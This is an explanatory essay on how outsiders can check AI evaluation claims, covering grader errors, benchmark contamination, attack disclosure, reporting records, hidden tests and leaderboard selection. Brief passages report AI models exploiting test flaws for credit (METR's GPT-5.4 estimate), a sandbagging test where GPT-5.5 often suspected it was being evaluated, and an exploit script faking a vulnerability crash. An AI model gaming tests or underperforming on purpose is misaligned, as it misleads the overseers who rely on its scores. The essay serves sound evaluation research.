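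One exploit was supposed to trigger a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software that contained Heartbleed, but it crashed both the vulnerable and the patched versions. The script had passed OpenSSL an invalid value that crashes any version. According to a comment in the code, the value was there to "simulate vulnerability". The crash matched the description of the flaw, so the log from the vulnerable version would have looked like a convincing success.

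Chen also compared the graders' announcements with the verdicts from the patched versions. The graders announced success in six of the ten cases where the sign disappeared after the patch (a sensitivity of 60%) and correctly withheld it in nine of the 20 where the sign remained (a specificity of 45%). Because they announced success in 60% of the apparently genuine cases and 55% of the others, their announcements barely helped to distinguish the two. The sample is small, and the 95% intervals are wide (31–83% for sensitivity and 26–66% for specificity).

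These numbers are less certain than the method. Chen is the preprint's only author, describes the results as exploratory, and took all the cases from one benchmark. Some of the "patched" versions came from outdated software sources that contained no fix, so a sign that remained there may have been genuine. Five of the ten cases that Chen treated as genuine did not match their descriptions. Better verdicts could raise or lower the sensitivity and specificity. The OpenSSL case, which does not depend on any of this, is enough to show why a success message needs a control.

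### Rewriting the questions

Contamination causes a similar problem for capability scores, because a model that has memorised the answers will do equally well every time someone repeats the test. A checker can write new versions of the questions that require the same skill and see whether the score falls.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports such a test of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The model scored 75.8% on 89 coding tasks from an existing benchmark and 62.5% on 89 modified tasks, a drop of 13.3 points. If we treat the two sets as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 6.9 points, so the drop is borderline statistically significant. Comparing the model's results on each task and its modified version would give a more precise estimate.

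Even if the drop were certain, it would not prove memorisation, because the modified tasks may be harder. Researchers can check this by giving both versions to a model whose training ended before the originals were published. If that model's score fell from 60% to 55%, difficulty would probably account for about 5 points of the 13-point drop, and about 8 would need another explanation. This assumes the changes make the tasks harder by the same amount for both models.

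*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also describes a more direct sign. A task on musical harmony had a hidden test that checked four vocal ranges. When the researchers asked another Chinese model, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, to list its instructions, it included all four ranges, which were not in the instructions. This is suspicious, but the model could have learned the ranges elsewhere, since textbooks give fairly standard ones for choir voices.

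Researchers can study contamination more cleanly by causing it. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) trained small open models on 660 of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other 659 stayed unseen, so any extra advantage on the first group came from the leak. The paper also made a version that reworded every question but kept the numbers and the answer, to imitate a leak that a search for exact copies would miss.

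Such leaks are a problem for anyone checking results. Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) says that paraphrases, partial solutions and online discussions can remain. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites research showing that paraphrased questions can raise scores and that a search for matching phrases can miss them. For the same reason, a model that does equally well on reworded questions may still have memorised the answers. Changing the numbers in a question so that its answer changes is a better test.

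A checker can also test whether a model was trained on a benchmark file by changing only the order of the questions, as *Excess Separability* describes. The order in the file is usually arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should be no more likely to favor that order than any other. Such a model has a 1 in 100 chance of assigning a higher probability to the official order than to each of 99 random ones. The checker needs access to the model's probabilities, and the method will miss a model that was trained on the questions one at a time or on reworded versions.

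Entirely new questions avoid most of these difficulties. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that generates them. To test for memorisation, the researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to supply it. The exact wording of a wrong option is hard to deduce, so a correct guess suggests the model has seen the question. All three models were right much less often on the new questions than on existing benchmarks. But new questions stop being new once they are published, which is one reason some evaluators keep their test sets hidden.

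### Publishing an attack without helping attackers

Checkers can change the attack, the target or the test questions more easily when they have the code, the test cases and the attacks. Only four of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined came with complete source code, so they wrote their own versions and released them along with their attacks. But criminals can download these materials too, and a working attack on a widely used model helps people who could never have found it themselves.

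Software security has long faced this problem, and its usual answer is coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to prepare a fix, often about 90 days. The finder publishes the details once the fix is ready or the deadline passes. Without a deadline, the maker could ignore the report and leave its users exposed. OpenSSL released its fix for Heartbleed on the day the bug became public. Attackers could still exploit servers that had not been updated, but the owners now knew they needed to install the fix.

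Coordinated disclosure works less well for language models than for ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines, but an AI developer may be able to block only the known examples of an attack, while variations still succeed. The disclosure deadline may then pass without a real fix. Developers also cannot repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. An attack may also work on several companies' models, so the finder has to warn all of them.

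Checkers often don't need the most dangerous material. A developer can publish the details needed to judge an attack success rate, such as the number of attempts and the grading rule, without revealing a working attack. For material that checkers do need, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors normally publish everything. If that created a serious risk, authors would instead show the sensitive material to a confidential panel or approved auditors. If even this was impossible, they could still mention the result, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

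This is a sensible compromise, but even justified secrecy can leave errors undetected. Fort had a strong motive to examine the attack on his own defence, and he found an error that its developers had missed. A small panel might not include anyone like him. There is little reason to withhold anything about research on image classifiers that nobody relies on. The case for delay or restricted access is much stronger when an attack works on a model that millions of people use, or when the test cases contain dangerous knowledge.

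## What evaluators publish so that others can check them

Most ways of checking a result depend on details that only the evaluator has. Mavrin had to work out which tools OpenAI had given gpt-oss, Angermeir and colleagues had to guess a model version, and Chouldechova and colleagues often couldn't tell how a paper had calculated its attack success rate. The original evaluators could have written these details down with little effort.

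### A record for one score

Suppose an evaluator reruns GPT-5 mini on SWE-bench Verified and the model solves 299 of the 500 tasks. The table shows what the evaluator could publish to let an outsider check the score. The entries are invented, but the harness, limits and grader follow the SWE-bench team's run.

| Item | Entry | What a stranger can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Performance with a simple harness, not the most the model can do | Whether the conclusions go beyond the test |
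| Model | Dated version of GPT-5 mini, on OpenAI's own servers, 3 June 2026 | Whether a rerun uses the same model |
| Settings | Medium reasoning effort; no temperature setting available; usual safeguards on | Whether a different setting explains a different score |
| Prompts | Full text, including what the harness adds; two earlier wordings, tried on 20 tasks from outside the 500 | Whether the model broke a rule, and whether the evaluator fitted the prompt to the test |
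| Harness | mini-SWE-agent, with a code that identifies the exact version; 250 steps or $3 per task | Whether a rerun gives the model the same tools and budget |
| Tasks | All 500, with the hash of the task file; no internet access | Whether the questions are sound, and whether the answers have leaked |
| Attempts | One per task, in a single full run | Whether the score is a single-attempt rate or the best of several |
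| Grader | The benchmark's unit tests, with their version | Whether the same patches get the same verdicts |
| Exclusions | None; 16 tasks crashed and count as failures | What the score would be under another rule |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of 2.2 points; a file with the outcome of each task | Whether another run differs by more than chance |
| Logs | Complete, including the crashes and the trial runs | Whether the model cheated, refused or had a broken tool |
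| Funding and access | Evaluator paid the $18; ordinary customer account; OpenAI did not see the results first | Who might have wanted a particular score, and whether others can get the same access |

Evaluators should record exclusions because they can change the score. Counting the 16 crashes as failures gives 299 out of 500, or 59.8%, while leaving them out gives 299 out of 484, or 61.8%, even though the model did the same work. Either rule is defensible, and a reader who knows about the crashes can apply the other one.

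Discarded prompts belong there too, because an evaluator can raise a score by adjusting the instructions until they suit the test. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, issued guidance called *Best Practice*. It describes such tuning as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks to adjust the set-up and keeping 20–30% for the final score. On SWE-bench Verified, that would leave 100 to 150 tasks for the final score, raising the standard error of a 60% score from 2.2 points to between 4 and 4.9. Trying out prompts on tasks from outside the benchmark, as in the table, avoids this loss of precision.

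The budget matters most when someone uses a score to argue that a model *can't* do something. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even that result was a lower bound on what the model could do. OpenAI also recommends considering the expected cost of each success. For GPT-5 mini, that cost is $18 divided by 299, or about 6 cents. An attack that costs $3 per attempt and works 2% of the time costs about $150 per success, which many criminals could afford.

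Two of the playbook's examples show what a reader would miss without the logs. METR first estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, at about 13 hours. After people reviewed the successes, METR stopped counting those that came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it believed that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test.

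Readers need the last row of the table to decide how much to rely on entries they can't test. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a reporting template with fields for conflicts of interest, payment, level of access, and the time, money and computing power available to the evaluator.

### What the guidance asks for

Several public bodies and research groups have published voluntary advice on what to report. The network advises evaluators who are independent of the developer to record the model version, the company hosting it, the exact code version, the settings, the prompts and the scoring method. They should also run several trials per task and report whether the model's safeguards were on. If a language model grades the answers, they should compare its grades with people's on a representative sample.

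But the network tells evaluators to retain full logs, not to publish them, so an evaluator could follow this instruction and still give outsiders very little to inspect. The guidance also excludes many of the tests that matter most for safety, including attempts to break safeguards and studies of whether a model helps people do harm. It excludes tests of agents too, so it does not formally apply to the coding score in the table, although the network says many of its practices are useful for agents.

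NIST, the US standards agency, goes further towards publication in its draft AI 800-2, which covers agents as well as models. It announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. Researchers at Princeton responded with *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which describes the draft's reporting practices. Under the draft, evaluators should quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims, and consider reporting the outcome of each task as well as the total. The draft lists releasing logs as an emerging practice.

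The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to treat logs as a prerequisite for judging an agent's safety. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, and the logs of a simulated customer-service test showed that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations, which the final scores would not have revealed. They also wanted evaluators to run each task several times and report how much the outcomes vary. An agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks has the same average score as one that fails 30% of the time on every task, but a business can avoid only the first agent's failures by giving those tasks to people.

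Canada's industry department, ISED, sets out broader principles in *What information should AI evaluators share?* It asks evaluators to disclose as much as possible by default and, unlike the network, also asks them to reveal their relationship with the developer. It accepts that they may have to withhold dangerous questions, attack methods and part of the test set, and suggests giving trusted bodies more detail than the public. Evaluators who withhold a dataset should still explain how they made and validated it.

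ISED also wants confidence intervals for almost all results, because a gap between two models may be due to chance if their intervals overlap. This is sensible when nothing else is available, but overlapping intervals can hide a real difference that a task-by-task comparison would reveal. For that comparison, readers need the outcome of each task, as NIST's draft suggests.

The narrower STREAM standard specifies what developers should report about benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities, so that third parties can interpret the results. It addresses only the quality of the report, so a developer could meet it by clearly describing a poor test.

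All this guidance asks for a clear account of the test. That agreement is only weak evidence that the guidance asks for the right items, because the organisations that wrote it influenced one another. The network took its design principles from NIST's draft, and Canada and the United States are both members of the network. CAISI, the NIST centre responsible for the draft, also hosted the network's discussions of best practice in December 2025.

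The network does not specify which items an evaluator with little money should publish first. In the *ReproBridge* experiment, removing the code or the set-up files harmed later reproduction attempts most, which suggests that these should be among the first. The outcome of each task should also rank high, because the evaluator already has it.

The network points out that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to be reproducible as well as valid. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act.

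### Software that writes most of the record

Filling in a long form for every score is tedious. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation Cards* that few evaluators have adopted this kind of documentation. Software can save much of the work by recording the details during the run.

Inspect is an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. An evaluator builds a test from a set of tasks, a procedure for getting answers from the model, and a scorer that grades them. Inspect then queries the model, handles errors and writes a log. Because the parts are separate, a checker can replace the scorer without changing the rest. The network recommends Inspect or a similar program, Moonshot, partly because evaluators who write their own code are more likely to make mistakes. Both programs come with many public benchmarks. The evaluator still has to explain the purpose of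 the test, justify any exclusions and disclose who funded it.

A bug in shared software can affect every result that relies on it, so repeating an Inspect evaluation in Inspect is a weaker check than repeating it in different software. Changing frameworks can also shift scores. OpenAI notes that when METR moved its time-horizon tests to Inspect from Vivaria, an earlier framework, it announced the change and retested models in Inspect. Otherwise, readers might have mistaken an effect of the software for progress in the models.

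Evaluators also need a common format, because they name and arrange results differently across leaderboards, papers and company blogs. Every Eval Ever is a format with a public repository of results. Converters translate the output of Inspect and other frameworks into the format. Its fields include the prompt template, the temperature and whether the developer, an outsider or both together ran the evaluation.

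Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards on top of this format. Their software combines the results with information about each model and a description of each benchmark that a language model has extracted from published sources. It also matches different names for the same model or benchmark. For example, a reader can trace a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 "on MATH" to an accuracy score on a particular version, MATH-500, in a collection by the company Artificial Analysis. Each card shows whether settings needed for a rerun are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports used a different set-up or got a noticeably different result.

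### What evaluators disclose in practice

Reuel and colleagues applied these cards to about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one of the settings they considered the minimum for a rerun. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agents, the minimum also includes an evaluation plan and limits on time or spending, and no result included either.

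Developers disclosed less than outsiders. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average. The benchmarks were also thinly documented, with the median benchmark having 10.7% of the information in a 28-field form, the equivalent of three fields.

These figures probably understate what evaluators have published. The researchers collected many results by converting files and copying leaderboards, so the data could be missing a setting that a developer mentioned only in a long report. Some blanks are harmless, since an evaluator of GPT-5 mini, for example, has no temperature to report. But a reader who finds a score on a leaderboard faces the same gaps, and neither explanation is likely to account for all of them.

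Only 1.8% of model and benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. How often those parties disagreed depends on how disagreements are counted. The scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of these pairs, but in 51.9% of 181 groups that contained results from different organisations on the same metric. The 5% threshold also ignores chance, which can easily produce such a gap on a small benchmark. The data therefore do not establish how often second reports contradict the first.

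Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. This is some evidence against the "evidential inversion" that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe, in which more important claims receive less disclosure. But it is weak, because anyone can run a public safety benchmark, while developers' most consequential safety claims often rest on confidential tests.

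The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which companies averaged 40 points out of 100, is a less direct measure. It grades companies on their overall openness, so a company's score doesn't establish whether it documented a particular test well enough for others to rerun it.

Developers could commit in advance to letting outsiders repeat their tests. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria. For third-party replication of capability tests, Anthropic scored highest with 50% and OpenAI came next with 25%, but both companies reserved the right to decide whether to allow it. For replication of safeguard tests, Anthropic again scored 50%, because it had promised to share evaluation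 materials publicly, and OpenAI again scored 25%. The other ten scored 10% or less. All twelve scored zero on letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, because none had promised to do so.

The scores depend partly on the researchers' judgement and describe written commitments, not what companies do. According to OpenAI, METR and Apollo Research have had access to its models' reasoning in evaluations since GPT-5, so outsiders may get more access than a framework guarantees. Written commitments still matter because a California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. A company that has promised only to consider outside testing would be especially hard to fine.

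### Whether a completed record shows that the work was done

A complete record can still describe bad work, or work that was never done. Reuel and colleagues concede that their completeness score measures "adequacy not rigor". Their form gives credit when a benchmark's documentation states its limitations, even if it leaves out the most serious one. Their reproducibility check does not require the hardware or the random seed (a number that fixes a program's random choices) to be reported, so a result can pass the check and still not repeat exactly.

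Some entries in the coding record are easy to test. Anyone can recompute the score from the 500 outcomes, compare the hash of the task file with that of their own copy, and rerun the unit tests on the model's patches without paying to run the model. Regrading a sample may be enough to reveal errors. If 15 of the 299 successes were really failures, a checker who regraded 60 successes at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one.

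Other entries are harder to confirm. An outsider can't see whether the evaluator made only one full run, read the logs carefully or received money from the developer. A form with a box for each of these might even make matters worse if readers take a tick as proof. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming.

Evaluators can make many of these claims easier to test by publishing data instead of assurances. "We validated the grader" gives readers almost no information. Evaluators could instead report that two people graded 50 randomly chosen answers and disagreed with the automatic grader on three, and include the answers and the labels. A reader could then repeat the grading and calculate that the grader's error rate is probably between 2% and 16%. Fabricating such an entry would also take more work than ticking a box, and others would have more chances to detect it.

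Hidden runs are a harder problem, because a description of one run cannot prove that there were no others. If random variation moves a score by about 1 point between runs, an evaluator who makes three runs and publishes only the best will raise the reported score by about 0.8 points on average. The effect is larger when an evaluator tries many prompts or harnesses and reports only the best result.

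Preregistration, or publishing a plan before the test, makes this kind of selection harder to hide. The evaluator states in advance which model, tasks and settings will count, so later changes are visible. The network calls preregistration best practice, but the field for a link to such a plan was empty throughout the data that Reuel and colleagues collected. An evaluator could also run the test privately and register the plan only after seeing a good result. Signed run records could make this harder if someone other than the evaluator controlled the computer or the secret key and disclosed every run.

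## Secret tests and restricted evidence

Publishing the full record of an evaluation lets outsiders check it, but also lets developers train models on the test questions. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly because models had memorised some of its fixes. An evaluator can rewrite the questions after they leak or keep them secret from the start. If the questions are secret, outsiders have to trust the people who hold them.

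### How a hidden test works

Contamination can happen without anyone cheating. Developers collect much of their training data from the web, and that data may include a test or a translation of it. Running a test can also leak it, because the evaluator of a commercial model has to send the questions to the company's servers, and the terms of use may let the company train on them. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the papers examined may have leaked test data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in this way. The leaks could include about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. The survey looked at how researchers had accessed the models, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI trained on the data.

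Rajore and colleagues describe who must be trusted when a model is tested on secret questions. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer sees the questions and has to be trusted not to keep them. If anyone can download the model, the owner of the questions can run it privately, but everyone else has to trust the owner to run the test properly. A third party can hold the model and the questions if the developer and the owner both trust it. Secure hardware can reduce the need for this trust.

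The games in ARC-AGI-3 show how a hidden test works. Each is a simple turn-based puzzle without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, a non-profit founded in 2024, makes the games and runs the official tests.

Anyone can play the public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a second, "semi-private" set, which it has to send to their developers' servers. It requires the developers to agree not to retain the data, but acknowledges that some of it may leak over time. A few trusted parties have access to a third, fully private set, which ARC Prize uses for its competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the equivalent set for the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, as "theoretically free from leakage". Competitors' programs had no internet access on that set. This ruled out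 GPT, Claude and similar systems, as ARC Prize notes, so the best-known models are tested on the less secure semi-private set.

ARC Prize checks whether its semi-private tasks have leaked by comparing scores on them with scores on the public tasks. Models can train on the public tasks, so if the gap between the two scores shrinks, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. This reasoning fits ARC-AGI-1, whose public tasks are easier than its semi-private ones. In ARC-AGI-3 the public games are harder, so a leak of the semi-private games should widen the gap.

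GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the leaderboard, but OpenAI reports 13.3% with the same harness on the public games, even though those are supposed to be harder. The model may have learned something from the public games, or the difference may be due to chance, since there are only 25 public games. When ARC Prize verifies outside submissions, it accepts a difference of up to 15 points on ARC-AGI-3, which is too wide a margin to reveal a small leak.

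### What "verified" covers

A verified score means ARC Prize ran the test itself on hidden tasks. It publishes the testing software, the model's settings and replays of games. Outsiders can inspect these and run the same software on the public games, but they cannot repeat the hidden test. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score. An academic panel reviews its policy and general approach, but not every result.

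ARC Prize also accepts donations from AI companies, including some whose models it tests. It discloses these donations, and under its policy, donors get no access to hidden tasks and no influence over results. Staff with a personal interest in a company may not take part in decisions about testing it.

Outsiders can check whether ARC Prize follows some of this policy. The policy caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, but the twelve runs that ARC Prize published for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each cost between $17,332 and $49,791. ARC Prize may have made an exception or forgotten to update the policy, neither of which would make the scores wrong.

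A verified score also applies only to the version tested. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% and 88% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, at estimated costs of $200 and $20,000 per task. The publicly released o3 scored 53% at its medium setting. All three figures can be accurate, but the first two do not describe the version most customers received.

### How Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

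ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the standard harness, Astra can carry forward notes to itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action and drops the oldest messages once the history exceeds 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning and, when the conversation gets too long, replaces earlier material with a summary ("compaction"). Astra scored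 higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning, so memory mattered more than reasoning effort here.

Both headline scores can be correct because they measure different things. The standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same minimal setup. The adapter is closer to how OpenAI sets up its own products, so it better indicates what a customer or attacker could achieve with Astra. Anyone arguing that a model is *below* a danger threshold should use the higher figure.

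Many people compared results from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the widely shared comparison, which TNW had also printed, was Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a harness that raised its scores. But although ARC Prize kept some games secret, it had published the standard harness and other games, so others could test OpenAI's case. OpenAI reported that keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. ARC Prize's own runs of Astra then showed a large effect on games that OpenAI was not supposed to have seen. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score and labels them clearly.

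### FrontierMath's hidden sponsor

FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems, shows what can go wrong when outsiders don't know who has access to a hidden test. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, announced it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch AI's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the funding. It acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3 and claimed a FrontierMath score of 25%.

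Epoch AI explained what OpenAI had received only after people had raised concerns, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's model, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed that only Epoch AI would use them.

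OpenAI had therefore run the o3 test itself, on problems whose answers it held. In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that Epoch AI should have been more open, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. A commenter replied that researchers could also use the problems to choose between versions of a model, which would fit the model to the test without training on it. An OpenAI employee denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide o3's development. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the 25% score was genuine, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen.

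Many people had taken the secrecy of the problems as a guarantee that no developer could prepare for them, but it did not guarantee this for OpenAI. None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. An evaluator can keep its questions secret and still publish who paid for them, who owns them and who has seen the answers.

### Who could have found the errors

An AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, according to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June after a human review. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which repeats Epoch AI's announcement. The old version thus ranked the models'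 mathematical ability fairly well but understated it.

Few people could have found these errors earlier. The authors and Epoch AI's reviewers had the problems and answers, and OpenAI had most of them. OpenAI had reason to report correct answers from its models that the grader had rejected, but less reason to report errors that raised their scores. Rival developers' models lost points to the same errors, but those developers had no access to the answer key.

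Everyone else could examine 12 published problems. In a random sample of that size, about five would probably have contained an error, and the chance of finding none would have been 0.58¹², or about 0.1%. But an evaluator is likely to take extra care over the examples it publishes, so a reader who found them sound would have learned little about the rest. Epoch AI could have learned more by publishing 20 problems chosen at random and dropping them from the test. That would have removed 6% of the benchmark and probably exposed about eight faulty problems.

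A wrong answer in a secret key can also help reveal a leak. Suppose the key lists 17 when the correct answer is 12. A model that answers 17 has either made the same mistake as the problem's author or had access to the key. One such match proves little, but repeated matches on obscure errors would be suspicious. Epoch AI could look for such matches in the answers it has already collected.

Some tests don't need to be secret. Epoch AI gives models unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which are public but have no answers to leak until somebody finds them. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time. For some solutions, Epoch AI links to the full transcript and a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This works well in mathematics because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, but each problem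 stops being a clean test once its solution appears in training data.

### Private attempts at Chatbot Arena

Even a test with new questions every day can give misleading scores if developers choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, shows visitors answers from two anonymous models and asks which they prefer. It turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Willison (2025) notes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that these ratings affect billions of dollars of investment.

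*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that a few companies had an unfair advantage because they could privately test several unreleased versions of their models and publish only the best score. According to Cohere, an AI company whose researchers helped write the paper, the study covered 2 million votes on 243 models. In the most extreme case, one company privately tested 27 versions.

Such selection can raise a score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical versions each get a rating with a 95% interval of plus or minus 20 points (a standard error of about 10). The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, by luck. If that rating is based on 2,000 votes, adding 2,000 from new visitors would cut the error to about 10 points, and adding 18,000 would cut it to about 2.

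In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena similarly estimates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks as more votes arrive. It says a graph in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggesting gains of over 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of random variation. It also points out that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could use it, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models under it. According to LMArena, the paper's 112% figure for the possible performance gain from training on Arena data came from a different benchmark with 500 fixed questions.

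LMArena is probably right that luck alone doesn't produce a lasting gain of 100 points. When the versions differ, choosing the highest scorer can select a better model, or one that is better at pleasing Arena visitors. But LMArena confirmed in its reply that companies could test many versions and that it published results only for publicly available models. Readers who see one score can't tell whether it was the only attempt or the best of 27. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Publishing the number of versions behind every score would be simpler and would also cover companies that tested ten or fewer.

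ARC Prize's rules leave a similar gap. When ARC Prize tests an unreleased model, it publishes the results within 30 days of the model's public release, and sponsors cannot delay this. But there is no deadline for publishing the results of a version that is never released. A company could in principle have several versions tested and release the one that did best, although ARC Prize says it doesn't offer its tests as a development tool.

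### Matching the claim to the evidence

Evaluators sometimes have to withhold much more than the test questions. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose disclosure rules for dangerous attacks that also cover other sensitive evidence. Under these rules, papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would list each safety claim with the model version and test conditions behind it and one of three levels of disclosure. The claim could be no stronger than that level allows.

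| Tier | When it applies | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material misuse, security, privacy or legal risk | Anyone | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | Release is risky, but confidential review is possible | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | Nobody outside | Background only, not a decision to release a model |

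In an invented example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a paper claims that a model is below a threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A panel privately receives the 2,400 prompts, the scores and the grading rules, and the public gets a summary. A second claim, about a public set of prompts, goes in the first tier because anyone can check it. A third claim, that no growing problem appeared in 90 days of monitoring, stays in the paper as context but cannot be used to justify releasing the model.

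This is better than demanding that authors publish everything or accepting whatever they say. But the invented panel finds the main claim "adequately supported" within its stated scope even though nobody tested the model in an agent harness or checked whether it recognised the test. Astra's scores show how much a weak harness can lower measured ability. The evidence would support only the narrower claim that the model stayed below the threshold when used without an agent harness. That limit belongs in the claim because many readers will see only the label "Confidentially Reviewed".

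### How authors could game the tiers

Authors who want to avoid public scrutiny could exaggerate the danger of releasing their evidence. Under the proposal, reviewers check the choice of tier and the panel can require more disclosure. However, the usual penalty for a poor justification is a request to revise it. Rejection is reserved for bad faith, which is hard to prove, so authors would risk little by exaggerating.

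"Legal risk" is an especially easy excuse because authors can create it themselves by signing a contract. Epoch AI could not name its sponsor under its agreement with OpenAI, and a developer could sign a similar agreement covering an embarrassing test. The proposal would be stronger if it rejected secrecy that authors agreed to for commercial reasons.

Others could keep their claims out of the system. A paper falls under the rules if it argues that a model is safe to release, or if it reports a test for one of four dangerous abilities: weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, self-replication and strategic deception. The second condition covers papers that report such tests without drawing a conclusion about safety. But the rules would not cover a paper that reports, without comment, that a model refuses 99% of other harmful requests, and the company could then call the model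 safe in a press release.

Authors could also show confidential reviewers only their best run, so the panel should ask for a record of every run. Reviewers may not have time to examine even one closely. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours of panel time per paper, which would allow 60 to 90 seconds for each of the 2,400 prompts in the example, even if reviewers did nothing else. Specialists missed many of FrontierMath's errors for much longer than that.

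The reviewers may be too close to the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues say in the main text that only unaffiliated academics and staff of government safety institutes could join the panel. Their detailed rules also allow people from testing organisations, if no single leading developer supplies most of the organisation's funding. An organisation that got 30% of its money from each of three developers would qualify. A cap on total industry funding would close this gap.

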